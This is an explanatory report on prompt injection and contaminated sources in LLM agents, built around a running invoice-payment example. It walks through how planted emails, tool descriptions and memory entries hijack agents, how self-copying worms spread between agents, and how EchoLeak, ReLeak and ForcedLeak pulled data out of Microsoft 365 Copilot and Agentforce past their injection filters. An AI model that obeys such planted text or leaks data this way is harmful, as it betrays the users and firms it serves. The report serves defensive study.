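# Prompt injection and contaminated sources as threats to whole AI systems

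## How outside text enters an AI system

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The attacker writes something that the model will later read, and the model then does what the attacker wants instead of, or in addition to, what its user asked for. *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on threats to such software, defines prompt injection as an attempt to give instructions through content that has no authority to give them. Source contamination is a broader term for any malicious or corrupted content in a document, tool, database or memory that the software relies on, including false content that contains no instructions.

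Prompt injection and contaminated sources matter most for agents. An agent is a language model that uses tools, data sources and usually a memory to take several steps towards a goal. When planted text manipulates a chatbot, the result is a bad answer. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that a manipulated agent instead takes an action, such as leaking a record, deleting a row or making a bank transfer.

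### The parts of an agent and one pass through its loop

Suppose a firm runs an AI assistant that reads email, searches the web and pays invoices, and an employee types, "Pay this month's bill from the cleaning company."

The model at the centre of the assistant only takes in text and puts out text. The developer supplies a system prompt, which gives standing instructions on the assistant's job and rules. The employee's sentence is the user request. Ordinary program code around the model passes its commands to the tools and carries the results back. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, calls this code the scaffolding. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 128 papers, divides the tools into retrieval tools, which fetch information, and execution tools, which change something, for example by sending an email, running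 a command or making a payment.

The firm's contracts and supplier records sit in a retrieval store, a searchable collection of documents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the points at which agents are open to attack, describes the usual way software retrieves passages from such a store. The software turns the query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds stored passages with similar numbers, and adds them to the model's context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. This process selects passages that resemble the query, but doesn't check whether they are true or who wrote them.

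Outside text can also enter through the assistant's memory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists four kinds of memory: the running conversation, a store that lasts for one session, a store that outlasts the session, and learned patterns of tool use. The assistant may also work with other agents, such as one that keeps the firm's books and receives a summary of each payment.

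For the cleaning company's bill, the parts work together roughly like this:

1. The scaffolding assembles the context: the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, any relevant notes from memory, and the employee's request.
2. The model reads all of it and writes a tool call, for instance a search of the inbox for the latest invoice.
3. The scaffolding runs the search and appends the email it finds to the context.
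4. The model reads the context again, now longer, and writes the next call. This might be a web search to check the supplier's details, and after that a payment with an amount and an account number.
5. If the system has a policy enforcer, a component outside the model that allows or blocks each proposed action, it checks the payment. The payment tool sends the money, the scaffolding appends the confirmation, and the model writes a note to memory and reports to the employee.

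A stranger's text enters at step 3. The assistant cannot ignore it and still do its job, because the text contains the amount and the account number. The developer cannot write down every step beforehand either, because the model chooses its next step based on the request and what it observes along the way, as *Agent-Sentry* describes. Even an honest email therefore affects what the assistant does. If an invoice gives the amount as "see our customer portal", for example, the assistant is right to go to the portal.

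Kim and colleagues grade agents on seven scales of flexibility. The invoice assistant scores at or near the top of several because it takes in arbitrary outside data, its model decides the order of work, and it can change things in the world. They find that, in general, each kind of flexibility makes an agent more useful but also gives attackers more ways to exploit it.

### One sequence of tokens

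An employee can easily tell her manager's request from the small print of an invoice because they arrive by different routes and look different. The difference is much less clear inside a language model, because software splits all the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts them in a single sequence. The model predicts the next token from that sequence.

The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), which documents the building of a language model, explains that a chat template encodes the texts of a conversation into one token sequence, and that developers must decide how to mark speakers and separators. The PLaMo developers considered two schemes for tasks that include both an instruction and material to work on. The first treated the material as the user's text and put the instruction in a higher-ranking role. The second, which they adopted, treated the instruction as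 the user's text and the material as context. The model therefore has to learn a convention for separating instructions from material.

The markers indicate how much authority each piece of text should have. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended order: the system prompt outranks the user, and the model should use text from a tool as information but never follow it as instructions. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text, and Ye and colleagues report that models do not follow them reliably. The models they studied judged who was speaking largely from how the text sounded. A model can therefore give a line in an email some of an employee's authority because it reads like an employee's request, even though it is marked as tool output.

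Security engineers have dealt with a similar problem in databases. In an SQL injection, a visitor to a website types a fragment of SQL, the language programs use to query a database, into a form. The site pastes the fragment into a query, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer sends the query with a blank in it, and the database works out the query's structure before the visitor's text goes into the blank. Because the structure is already fixed, whatever the visitor typed can only be a value.

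The same approach does not work for prompts. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that a database engine handles instructions and data differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token. He concludes that the flaw may never be fully fixed. Narisetty and colleagues add that SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. A model therefore has no point after which it can treat all remaining text as data.

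The available measurements agree, though some are old. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models that were then among the best and found no dedicated mechanism in any of them for telling instructions from data. Putting the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message did not solve the problem. Neither better prompts nor further training produced a model that separated the two reliably and remained useful.

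*ASIDE* (2025) describes an attempt to build the separation into the model. An ordinary model turns a token into the same list of numbers whether it belongs to an instruction or a document. ASIDE rotates the numbers for document tokens, so every token carries the distinction. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without special safety training. This improves on a marker at the start of a passage, but the model still has to learn what to do with the difference, whereas a database cannot execute a value supplied to a parameterised query.

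### Injected instructions, false facts and poisoned training

In direct injection, the hostile text arrives in the user's turn. The user may be trying to get around the developer's rules, or an attacker may have slipped a sentence into an otherwise innocent request. In indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in outside content that the agent reads while working for someone else. David C gives the example of a candidate who hides text in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to approve the application. In the invoice case, the hidden instruction would be a line in the supplier's email addressed to whatever software reads the inbox.

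Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave indirect injection its name and its first systematic account, in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the person typing was the attacker. Greshake and colleagues asked what happens when the attacker never touches the system, and sorted the ways in:

- passive routes, where the text waits on a web page or in a code repository until a search retrieves it;
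- active routes, such as an email to someone whose assistant will process it;
- user-driven routes, where a person copies text from an attacker's site and pastes it into the chat.

The researchers tested the idea on a mock chat application that could search the web, read the open page, fetch web addresses, read and send email, consult an address book and store notes. The invoice assistant has nearly the same tools, plus the ability to make payments. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, by hiding instructions in a web page's invisible comments and having the chatbot's sidebar read the page. The instructions steered the model, in most cases for the rest of the conversation. Prompts that Bing's filter blocked when a user typed them got through when they were in a web page.

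These demonstrations showed that the attack works on a real product and can enter a system through many routes, but they did not measure how frequent it is. The researchers had prepared the content that the mock tools returned, and their injections against a code-completion tool lost much of their effect inside larger programs.

False facts can contaminate a system without any injected instruction. Kim and colleagues treat this separately from injection and give attacker-supplied values for sensitive financial parameters as an example. An email that gives the cleaning company's account number as 4471 when the true one is 4417 needs no instruction, because the employee has already ordered the payment. A parameterised SQL query would not protect against this either, because it ensures only that the account number is treated as a value, not that the value is correct.

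Training-data poisoning happens before the agent runs. An attacker plants material in the text a developer uses to train a model, which alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Kim and colleagues describe hidden triggers planted this way that stay dormant until a later input activates them. Chu notes that such a trigger leaves no trace in the agent's memory for an auditor to find. The subject here is the content an agent reads while it runs. That includes false documents in the retrieval store, although people often call this "poisoning" too. The firm can remove such a document by deleting it, which it can't do with a behaviour learned in training.

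### The confused deputy, with its sources and sinks

The assistant has access to the firm's bank account, which neither the cleaning company nor a criminal writing in its name has. The attack gets the assistant to use that access for the wrong person. The old computer security term for a program in this position is a "confused deputy", meaning a privileged program that someone without authority tricks into using its own authority. David C thinks this is a better model for prompt injection than SQL injection is, but adds that engineers can repair a classic confused deputy, while a language model is "inherently confusable".

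Source and sink are the two ends of such an attack. In the terms of OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), a source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous under that influence. The attacker needs both. In the invoice assistant, several parts serve as both:

| Part of the assistant | As a source | As a sink |
|---|---|---|
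| Email | Anyone who knows the address can write to it | Sending can carry the firm's data out |
| Web | Anyone can publish a page | Opening an address can carry data out inside the address |
| Supplier records | Staff may have filed documents from outside | None, while the assistant can only read them |
| Memory | Notes may repeat earlier outside text | A false note can mislead later sessions |
| Payments | Whoever sends money writes the payment reference | Money leaves the account |
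| Other agents | Their messages may pass on what they have read | They may act on what the assistant tells them |

Tool descriptions are another source of outside text, and they are easy to overlook. Kim and colleagues point out that the maker of a third-party tool can put instructions in its name or description. In the invoice assistant, those instructions would be in the context before any email arrives.

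The supplier records also deserve some suspicion. *Agent-Sentry* counts a retrieval tool as trusted if the system's owner fully controls it, and gives an email program's contact list as an example. That is generally reasonable, but if an employee copies a bank account number from an email into the supplier records, a trusted source then contains a stranger's claim.

Researchers mostly assume the same attacker. Narisetty and colleagues set out the standard version, in which the attacker controls the content of at least one untrusted channel, knows how the system and its defences work, and can adapt the attack to them. The attacker does not control the model's weights or the enforcement layer, which permits or blocks actions. The system prompt and the user's input count as trusted, while retrieved documents, web pages, emails, tool results, stored memories and the output of other agents count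 as untrusted. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same division between trusted prompts and a partly compromised environment.

The weak spot in this scheme is the user, because an employee can paste an attacker's text into her own request, as Narisetty and colleagues concede. Greshake and colleagues described this user-driven route in 2023. Chu observes another difficulty, that most agents in practice treat text from the environment as highly trusted. Chu ranks the environment last among the parties whose instructions an agent should follow, after the developer, the operator (the business that deploys the agent) and the user, in that order.

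### Scoring attacks and defences

Two measures recur throughout the research. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated conditions. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, with or without a defence in place. Both are needed to judge a system, because an assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no legitimate tasks.

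Many of the published figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in a paper of the same name. It simulates four workplaces filled with invented data and gives the agent 74 tools to use in them. A user task is something an honest user might want; one of them asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark plants the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have written it. Within each workplace, Debenedetti and colleagues pair every user task with every injection task:

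| Workplace | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Debenedetti and colleagues report three figures. Benign utility is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of the 629 attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of those 629 cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. A case can count toward neither of the last two figures, since an agent may ignore the attacker and still fail the user's task. They score each case with ordinary code that checks the results, such as whether money left the account. They avoided using a language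 model as the judge because an injection that takes over the agent might take over the judge too.

In the first results, the models of 2024 completed fewer than 66% of the tasks with no attack, and attacks succeeded against the best of them in fewer than 25% of cases. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. They suggest that this is because weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection had worked. The two figures therefore belong together, since a low attack success rate can reflect a model's limited ability as well as its resistance to attack.

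Xiang and colleagues consider AgentDojo's tasks and attacks too simple and too static. The benchmark has also grown. The original paper had 629 pairs of user and injection tasks, while *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900, so AgentDojo percentages from different years may not cover the same cases.

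## How contamination spreads through a workflow

A planted email can have effects after the run in which an agent read it, because agents carry information forward. Contaminated content can pass through five stages: it enters the context, influences a plan or a choice of tool, is saved to memory or a shared document, reaches another agent, and leads to an action with real effects. Some attacks skip stages. For example, a hidden instruction that triggers an immediate payment doesn't need to be stored or passed to another agent.

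Each component tends to trust content as much as it trusts the component that handled it last. Suppose a criminal emails the firm in the cleaning company's name. In the email, the criminal claims that the company's account number is now 4471 and asks any software that reads the inbox to update its notes. The true number is still 4417.

| Stage | In the invoice assistant | Trust wrongly inherited |
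|---|---|---|
| Entry | An inbox search returns the email, and the scaffolding adds it to the context | The firm runs the inbox and the search tool, so the result passes for the firm's own data |
| Influence | The model skips the check against the supplier records and prepares a payment to 4471 | The payment appears to carry out the employee's request |
| Storage | The assistant writes a note giving the cleaning company's account as 4471 | The assistant wrote the note, so it passes for the company's own record |
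| Transfer | The bookkeeping agent receives the number in a summary and updates its files | The message comes from another of the firm's agents |
| Action | The payment tool sends the money | The bank receives valid credentials from a real customer |

The instruction disappears when the assistant saves the note. A filter might have caught the command in the email, but the note is an ordinary statement about a supplier, and false statements are a hard problem even without commands. When an employee asks next month for the bill to go to the usual account, the assistant pays the criminal again, even if the criminal has sent nothing new and someone has deleted the original email.

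### Tool descriptions and tool results

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets one agent use tools from many makers. A program called an MCP server supplies both the tool descriptions and the results of each call.

A malicious server can plant text in its tool descriptions or in the results its tools return. A planted description can influence the model even if the agent never calls the tool. Chu describes a server that looks legitimate to the agent but hides instructions in its tool descriptions to extract data.

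A misleading tool description can also steer an agent without any hidden command. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. In the invoice case, the agent might choose a stranger's "verified supplier lookup" over the firm's own records and get 4471 back.

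The misplaced trust here began at installation, when someone at the firm approved the server, perhaps after reading its descriptions. The agent now accepts any text the server sends, which may include a description that the maker has rewritten since that one approval.

There is much less evidence on attacks of this sort that develop slowly. Chu searched the literature up to April 2026 and found no published defence against attacks that enter through the tool ecosystem and build up over several sessions. This count of papers shows where researchers have looked, but not how often such attacks succeed.

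### Poisoned memory

A memory poisoning attack succeeds only if the attacker gets content stored in the agent's memory, a later run retrieves it, and the model acts on it. Published success rates are hard to compare because they often measure different steps.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker can already write to part of the memory or retrieval store, for example by editing a Wikipedia page that the agent uses. The attacker plants a few records of past tasks that end in a harmful action. Each record contains a trigger, a short phrase chosen so that the search treats the planted records as close matches for any request containing it. Requests without the phrase retrieve genuine records as usual.

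The researchers tested three agents, which drove a car, answered questions and handled health records. They planted 20 of the driving agent's roughly 23,000 stored experiences. Across the three agents, an average of 81.2% of requests with the trigger retrieved only planted records, and 62.6% ended in the attacker's intended outcome, such as a collision. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by less than one percentage point. The abstract gives an attack success rate above 80%, which fits the retrieval rate, not the rate of intended outcomes.

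Even the 62.6% figure may overstate the poisoning's effect. In one test on the health-records agent, a rival attack filled the retrieved examples with planted records in only 9.4% of cases, yet 45.8% of cases ended in the harmful outcome. Some of the gap could come from cases where only some of the retrieved examples were planted, or from the agent making the same mistake without being attacked. The attack also needs somebody to put the trigger in the user's request, which the criminal writing to the invoice assistant can't easily arrange.

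A year later, *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) described MINJA, an attack that doesn't require write access to the agent's memory. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory all users share. The agent saves past requests with the reasoning it followed, and retrieves similar ones as worked examples. The attacker's requests lead the agent to reason that patient A's data are now filed under patient B, and the agent saves that reasoning itself. When someone later asks about patient A, the agent may trust the saved example because it comes from its own history, and fetch patient B's prescription.

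Across four datasets, 98.2% of the attack requests led the agent to produce the wrong reasoning to store, and 76.8% of later requests about the victim led it to produce the reasoning the attacker had chosen. The second rate ranged from 57.0% on one hospital dataset to 98.9% on a shopping task.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The memories started with four honest records or none, and *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) criticises the evaluation for largely using idealised settings. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of honest requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on the hospital dataset fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but it stayed above 80% on two other datasets. Giving each user a separate memory would block the attack as described. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could hijack an account, which is possible but much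 harder than typing a request.

Another defense used a model to detect the attacker's requests. With a prompt written for the hospital agent, the model caught 131 of 135 attacks on one hospital dataset but none of the 135 on the shopping agent. With a more general prompt, it caught 123 of 135 on the same hospital dataset but also flagged 34 of 50 honest requests.

The criminal in the invoice example is in a weaker position than either of these attackers, because he can't write to the memory and doesn't use the assistant. He sends an email and hopes that the assistant saves something from it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that an earlier attack through web pages worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies a delayed version, in which the only tool action the attacker wants at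 first is a write to memory. The effect comes in a later session, so the session in which the agent read the planted text can look normal.

The fullest measurements of this route come from Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*. They strung AgentDojo tasks together into long sequences, with a fresh context for each task and a memory that carried over. The attacker's text appeared once, at the end of one tool result in the first task. The researchers then recorded whether five memory systems stored it, how often later tasks retrieved it, and how often the agent did what the attacker wanted. A partial or reworded version counted as stored or retrieved. These are the results with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, in percent:

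| Memory system | Text stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that met the attacker's goal | The same, with text optimised against that memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 44.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 21.0 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 29.8 |

Four of the five systems stored the attacker's text almost every time, but they differed in what happened afterwards. In one run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the text word for word, but its search returned only short facts about how things were related, none of which contained the text. The fifth system, Mem0, stored the text less often, possibly because it uses a model to extract facts from each session and discards the rest. *MemPoison* (2026) likewise reports that selective memories filter out crude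 attacks or split them into unconnected pieces, though the attack it presents is designed to survive that process.

With the optimised text, all five systems did what the attacker wanted more often in later tasks than in the task where the text arrived. For A-MEM, the rate rose from 19.4% in that task to 44.0% in later ones. A firm that monitors only the runs in which a system reads outside email would miss a large part of the damage.

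A well-filled memory gives some protection. Yang and colleagues also ran sequences that mixed all four workplaces, after loading the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations. The planted text then competed with legitimate records for retrieval, and the share of later tasks that met the attacker's goal ranged from 0% (Letta) to 5.3% (Memora). However, 45.2% of Memora's sequences still included at least one such task.

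There seems to be a trade-off between performance and security. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that writing to memory and retrieving from it aggressively improves performance on long tasks but also gives attackers more openings. The results with a filled memory fit this. A-MEM and Memora were best at answering questions about the honest conversations, and the attacker also influenced those two most often. Five systems is a small sample, though.

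Many agents store memory in plain files of instructions, notes and pending tasks, which the scaffolding loads into the context automatically. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, searched the source code of three agent frameworks and found 31 files that an agent could write and that would later return to its context. The software loaded 26 of these into the user's part of the prompt and 5 into the system prompt.

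Zha and Wang observed that models obeyed planted text more often when it arrived in the user's part of the input than in the system prompt, even though the system prompt ranks higher. The models apparently treated the text as a direct request and not as background. Zha and Wang give this result only as "high" against "lower", so the size of the difference is unknown. It is still a clear case of inherited trust. A stranger's text goes into a file of pending tasks, the scaffolding loads the file on a schedule, and the model receives the text as if the employee had just typed it.

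### Messages between agents

Contaminated text can also copy itself. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) demonstrated this with a worm called Morris II, which targets email assistants that save incoming mail to a retrieval store and consult it when drafting messages. The attacker sends one email that instructs the assistant to do something harmful and to repeat the instructions in its output. When an assistant later retrieves that email, its draft can include those instructions, along with private details from other emails. The recipient's assistant saves the message and can then spread the instructions in the same way.

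The researchers tested Morris II in a laboratory, using real emails from Enron and an application they had written themselves. It compromised a new assistant about once in every five emails that the model generated. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise notes that the work showed such a worm to be feasible but did not observe one on public email. It adds that "zero-click" here means only that the recipient need not open an attachment or follow a link. The assistant must still save, retrieve and process mail automatically.

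Cohen and colleagues also built a guardrail that flags output resembling the model's input, because text that copies itself appears in both. It caught every worm message in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of legitimate ones. Such a guardrail would probably not stop a false account number, because the number can appear in an ordinary summary that repeats no long passage from the input.

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, studied how prompt injections spread between agents in a single application. The agents work in a line, where only one reads outside documents and the others plan, summarise, edit and write. The researchers wrote 120 user instructions and paired them with documents containing attacks. They compared an injection that copied itself with one that only asked the reading agent to pass on a command.

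When every agent could see the full message history, self-copying injections succeeded more often than simpler ones in most kinds of attack, by about 14% with GPT-4o and by 209% with the older GPT-3.5. Data theft was an exception, because the simpler injection succeeded more often in longer chains of agents, probably because copying made an already complicated task harder. Limiting agents to part of the history made self-copying attacks succeed about 20% less often but did not stop them. The simpler injection then rarely got past the second agent.

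In another experiment, Lee and Tiwari simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. They took over one agent in each town at the start by replacing its instructions. The infection reached all 10 agents in the smallest town by turn 4.7 on average, and all 50 in the largest by about turn 11. It spread quickly at first and slowed as fewer uninfected agents remained.

The result depended on how the agents' memory worked. Each agent retrieved only three memories at a time, ranked partly by an importance score from 1 to 10 that a model assigned. The infection manipulated this model into giving it a 10. Without the manipulation, it scored 1.94 with GPT-4o, ranked below other memories, and died out after three turns.

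Agents in these systems accept a message from another agent as legitimate work, even when it only repeats what a stranger wrote. Lee and Tiwari found that labeling each message with its sender cut the attack success rate by only 5%. Combining the labels with an instruction never to alter the user's instructions brought the rate down to 3%. The attacks were handwritten, though, and the researchers acknowledge that automated ones might get past the labels.

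The 2024 experiments used models that developers have since replaced, but the method of spread has carried over to newer agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that gets an agent to write the attacker's text into its most trusted configuration file. The agent follows the text when it restarts and passes it to other agents. The text starts as a moderately trusted add-on and ends up with the authority of the agent's core settings. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which compares prompt injections with the stages of conventional malware, lists a worm called AgentHopper that spreads between coding assistants through shared code repositories. Two of the three AI worms it covers reached five attack stages, the most of any category.

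Zha and Wang report a worm that made three hops between different agent frameworks without being adapted to each one. They withhold the frameworks' names and much of the detail while the developers work on fixes, so outsiders can't yet check the result. They explain that worms often fail because agents summarise and paraphrase what they pass on, which can strip out the authoritative tone, the steps to follow or the request to make copies. Zha and Wang had to optimise their worm's text to survive this rewording.

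Summarising may give much less protection against false facts. A good summary of the criminal's email would drop the odd request to update notes but keep the new account number, because the bookkeeping agent needs it.

### From message to payment

When contaminated content leads to an action, that action may still pass the ordinary permission checks. The assistant is allowed to pay suppliers, the cleaning company is a supplier, and an employee did ask for the payment. Zha and Wang found this sort of access control insufficient against their worms because every step stayed within the agents' normal permissions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a procurement agent whose trusted identity makes fraudulent approvals look legitimate in the logs. It also lists misplaced trust between agents as a cause of cascading failure.

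Dividing the tools among several agents doesn't necessarily prevent an attack. In Lee and Tiwari's data-theft test, one agent could read outside documents, another could read the database, and a third could write code that sent data out. No single agent had everything the attacker needed, but the infection spread from one agent to the next and used the tools of each. The source was in one agent and the sink in another.

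### How far one contaminated item spreads

A small calculation, borrowed from the study of epidemics, helps to show when contamination dies out. Take one contaminated item, such as the false note. Suppose that *m* later runs read it, that each of these does what the attacker wants with probability *p*, and that each compromised run writes the content to one new place with probability *w*. The expected number of new contaminated items is then

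*R* = *m* × *p* × *w*

Suppose *p* is 0.02 and *w* is 0.5. If 20 later runs read the item, *R* is 20 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.2. Each item produces 0.2 new items on average, so the chain soon ends, and the expected total, counting the original, is 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 items. If 200 runs read it, *R* is 2, and the expected number of new items doubles with every generation, reaching 1,024 in the tenth. The model is equally resistant in both cases, and only the number of readers differs. The threshold between the two outcomes, where *R* is 1, is 100 readers.

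A chain that starts from one item can die out by luck even when the average, *R*, is above 1. With *R* at 2 and the figures above, the chance of this is about one in five. Harm can also occur when *R* is below 1. If 200 runs read the false note and none of them passes it on, *R* is 0, but four runs are still expected to pay the criminal.

The calculation assumes that *m*, *p* and *w* stay the same from one generation to the next, that nobody removes the contamination, and that there are always new places to contaminate. The last assumption fails in any finite system, which is why growth slowed in Lee and Tiwari's town. Paraphrasing can also weaken each successive copy, though an attacker can counter this by improving the text. When Yang and colleagues optimised the planted text against Letta, the share of retrievals that led to the attacker's goal rose from 23.6% to 64.1%.

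The most doubtful assumption is that runs succeed or fail independently. A firm usually runs the same model many times, so a given wording may work on nearly every run or on almost none. A *p* of 0.02 could then mean that one wording in 50 always works. With 20 readers, *R* would be 10 for that wording and 0 for the other 49. The average is still 0.2, which looks safe, but an attacker who can try many wordings can keep trying until one works.

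No study measures all three terms together, but some of the results above give rough values. In the tests with a filled memory, an average of about 21 tasks came after the planted text. Memora retrieved the text in 44.2% of them, or about 9 tasks, and 12.0% of those retrievals led to the attacker's goal. *m* × *p* is therefore about 1.1, so *R* is below 1 unless nearly every compromised run writes the text onward. For A-MEM with the optimised text, in the shorter sequences without the added history, *m* is about 7 and *p* is 0.47. Their product is about 3.4, so *w* would have to stay below 0.3 to keep *R* below 1.

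These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Some retrievals were of later copies, which makes *m* too high for a single item. But the tests ended after a few dozen tasks at most, while a supplier note might stay in use for years.

Morris II allows a similar estimate. If one in five of the emails an assistant generates compromises another assistant, *R* is 0.2 times the number of emails it generates while the planted message remains in its store. *R* passes 1 after five emails, which the assistant might generate in a morning. This estimate assumes that the laboratory rate holds and that each email reaches a new assistant of the same vulnerable kind.

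Defences differ in which term they lower:

| Term | Defences that lower it | Example in the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| *m*, the later runs that read the item | Separate memories for different users or tasks, expiry dates, keeping outside text out of files that load automatically | The note loads only when someone pays the cleaning company, and expires after a month |
| *p*, the chance that a reader does what the attacker wants | Training the model to resist, screening what it reads, keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans | A label marks the account number as an unconfirmed claim from an email |
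| *w*, the chance that a compromised run writes the content onward | Limits on writing to memory and sending messages, fixed fields instead of free text, checks for copied passages | Only an employee can change an account number in the supplier records |

Zha and Wang propose a defence that works on several terms at once. It targets a sequence in which an agent writes outside text to a file, later reads the file back, and then takes a high-risk action. The defence stops that text from returning to a context where it could steer the agent, which lowers *m*. It also keeps free-form summaries out of trusted memory, which lowers *w*, and restricts risky actions after an agent has read outside material. Zha and Wang report that it stopped all the attacks they demonstrated, and they prove that it prevents persistent worms under their formal conditions. One condition is that content keeps its untrusted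 label every time it moves, even when an agent rewrites an email as its own note.

Because the terms multiply, two modest defences can reduce *R* as much as one strong defence. Halving both *p* and *w* cuts an *R* of 2 to 0.5, provided that the wording that gets past one defence doesn't also get past the other. A payment limit changes none of the three terms, so the false note stays in place and spreads as before, but the firm loses less on each payment to 4471.

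## What attacks on deployed systems show

Most of the attacks described so far ran on test systems that the researchers had built or set up themselves. Attacks on commercial products show whether a stranger's text can do the same damage in software that firms rely on. Most accounts of these attacks come from security companies that sell protection against them, so it matters in each case whether a criminal carried out the attack or a researcher only demonstrated it.

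### EchoLeak and ReLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that answers an employee's questions using her email, documents and other files. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could steal this data by sending the employee a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished the patch in May, and the researchers published their report on 11 June.

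The employee didn't have to do anything unusual. When Copilot retrieved the email while working on one of her requests, the hidden instructions led it to gather private data from its context. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral, explains that the attack evaded both Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions and its filter for removing links from Copilot's answers.

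EchoLeak extracted data through the way Copilot displays its answers. In the basic method, injected text makes the model write a link with private data in the address, and the data reach the attacker's server when someone clicks. The software developer Willison (2025) notes that researchers had already used this method against a dozen other products. EchoLeak removed the need for a click by using an image, which also has an address and which software loads automatically.

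The Copilot flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports that customers didn't need to do anything to get the fix and that there was no evidence of malicious use. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* traces the exposure to the product's default settings, so firms were at risk without having changed anything.

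*Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Microsoft used a content security policy to control image loading after EchoLeak. Such a policy tells the browser which sites a page may load content from.

The same researchers found ways around Microsoft's protections again. Their company now belongs to Cato Networks, and on 3 December 2026 they published three more leaks from Copilot under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* says that they used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts. The source was an outside email, as in EchoLeak, and Copilot could read everything that the employee's own account could open. Microsoft's injection protections failed again too. What changed was how the data got out:

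- Copilot put the data into an image address, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, fetched the image from the attacker's server.
- Copilot saved a document that contained such an address, and Microsoft's background processing of saved files opened it.
- Copilot ran code that sent the data out directly from its sandbox, an isolated area for running code.

Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that the second method could work after the conversation had ended, and that Microsoft's documentation says the sandbox blocks outgoing traffic. In the first two methods, a Microsoft service contacted the attacker's server. Limiting the browser to trusted sites gives little protection if a trusted site will fetch the attacker's address on request.

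The researchers reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November, so no fix took longer than 109 days. Cato knows of no customer who lost data. Fadilpašić's article also reports no exploitation, although its headline refers to the researchers as hackers and uses the word "campaign".

### An expired domain on Salesforce's trusted list

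Salesforce sells software for keeping customer records, and its Agentforce platform lets firms run AI agents on those records. In 2025 Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, found an attack on Agentforce and named it ForcedLeak.

The source was a form on a firm's public website where potential customers leave their details. Noma, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), explained that an attacker could submit instructions through the form. The instructions would sit in the customer database as a sales enquiry until an employee asked the agent to process it. The agent would then collect other customers' data and send it out in a web request, as SecurityWeek describes.

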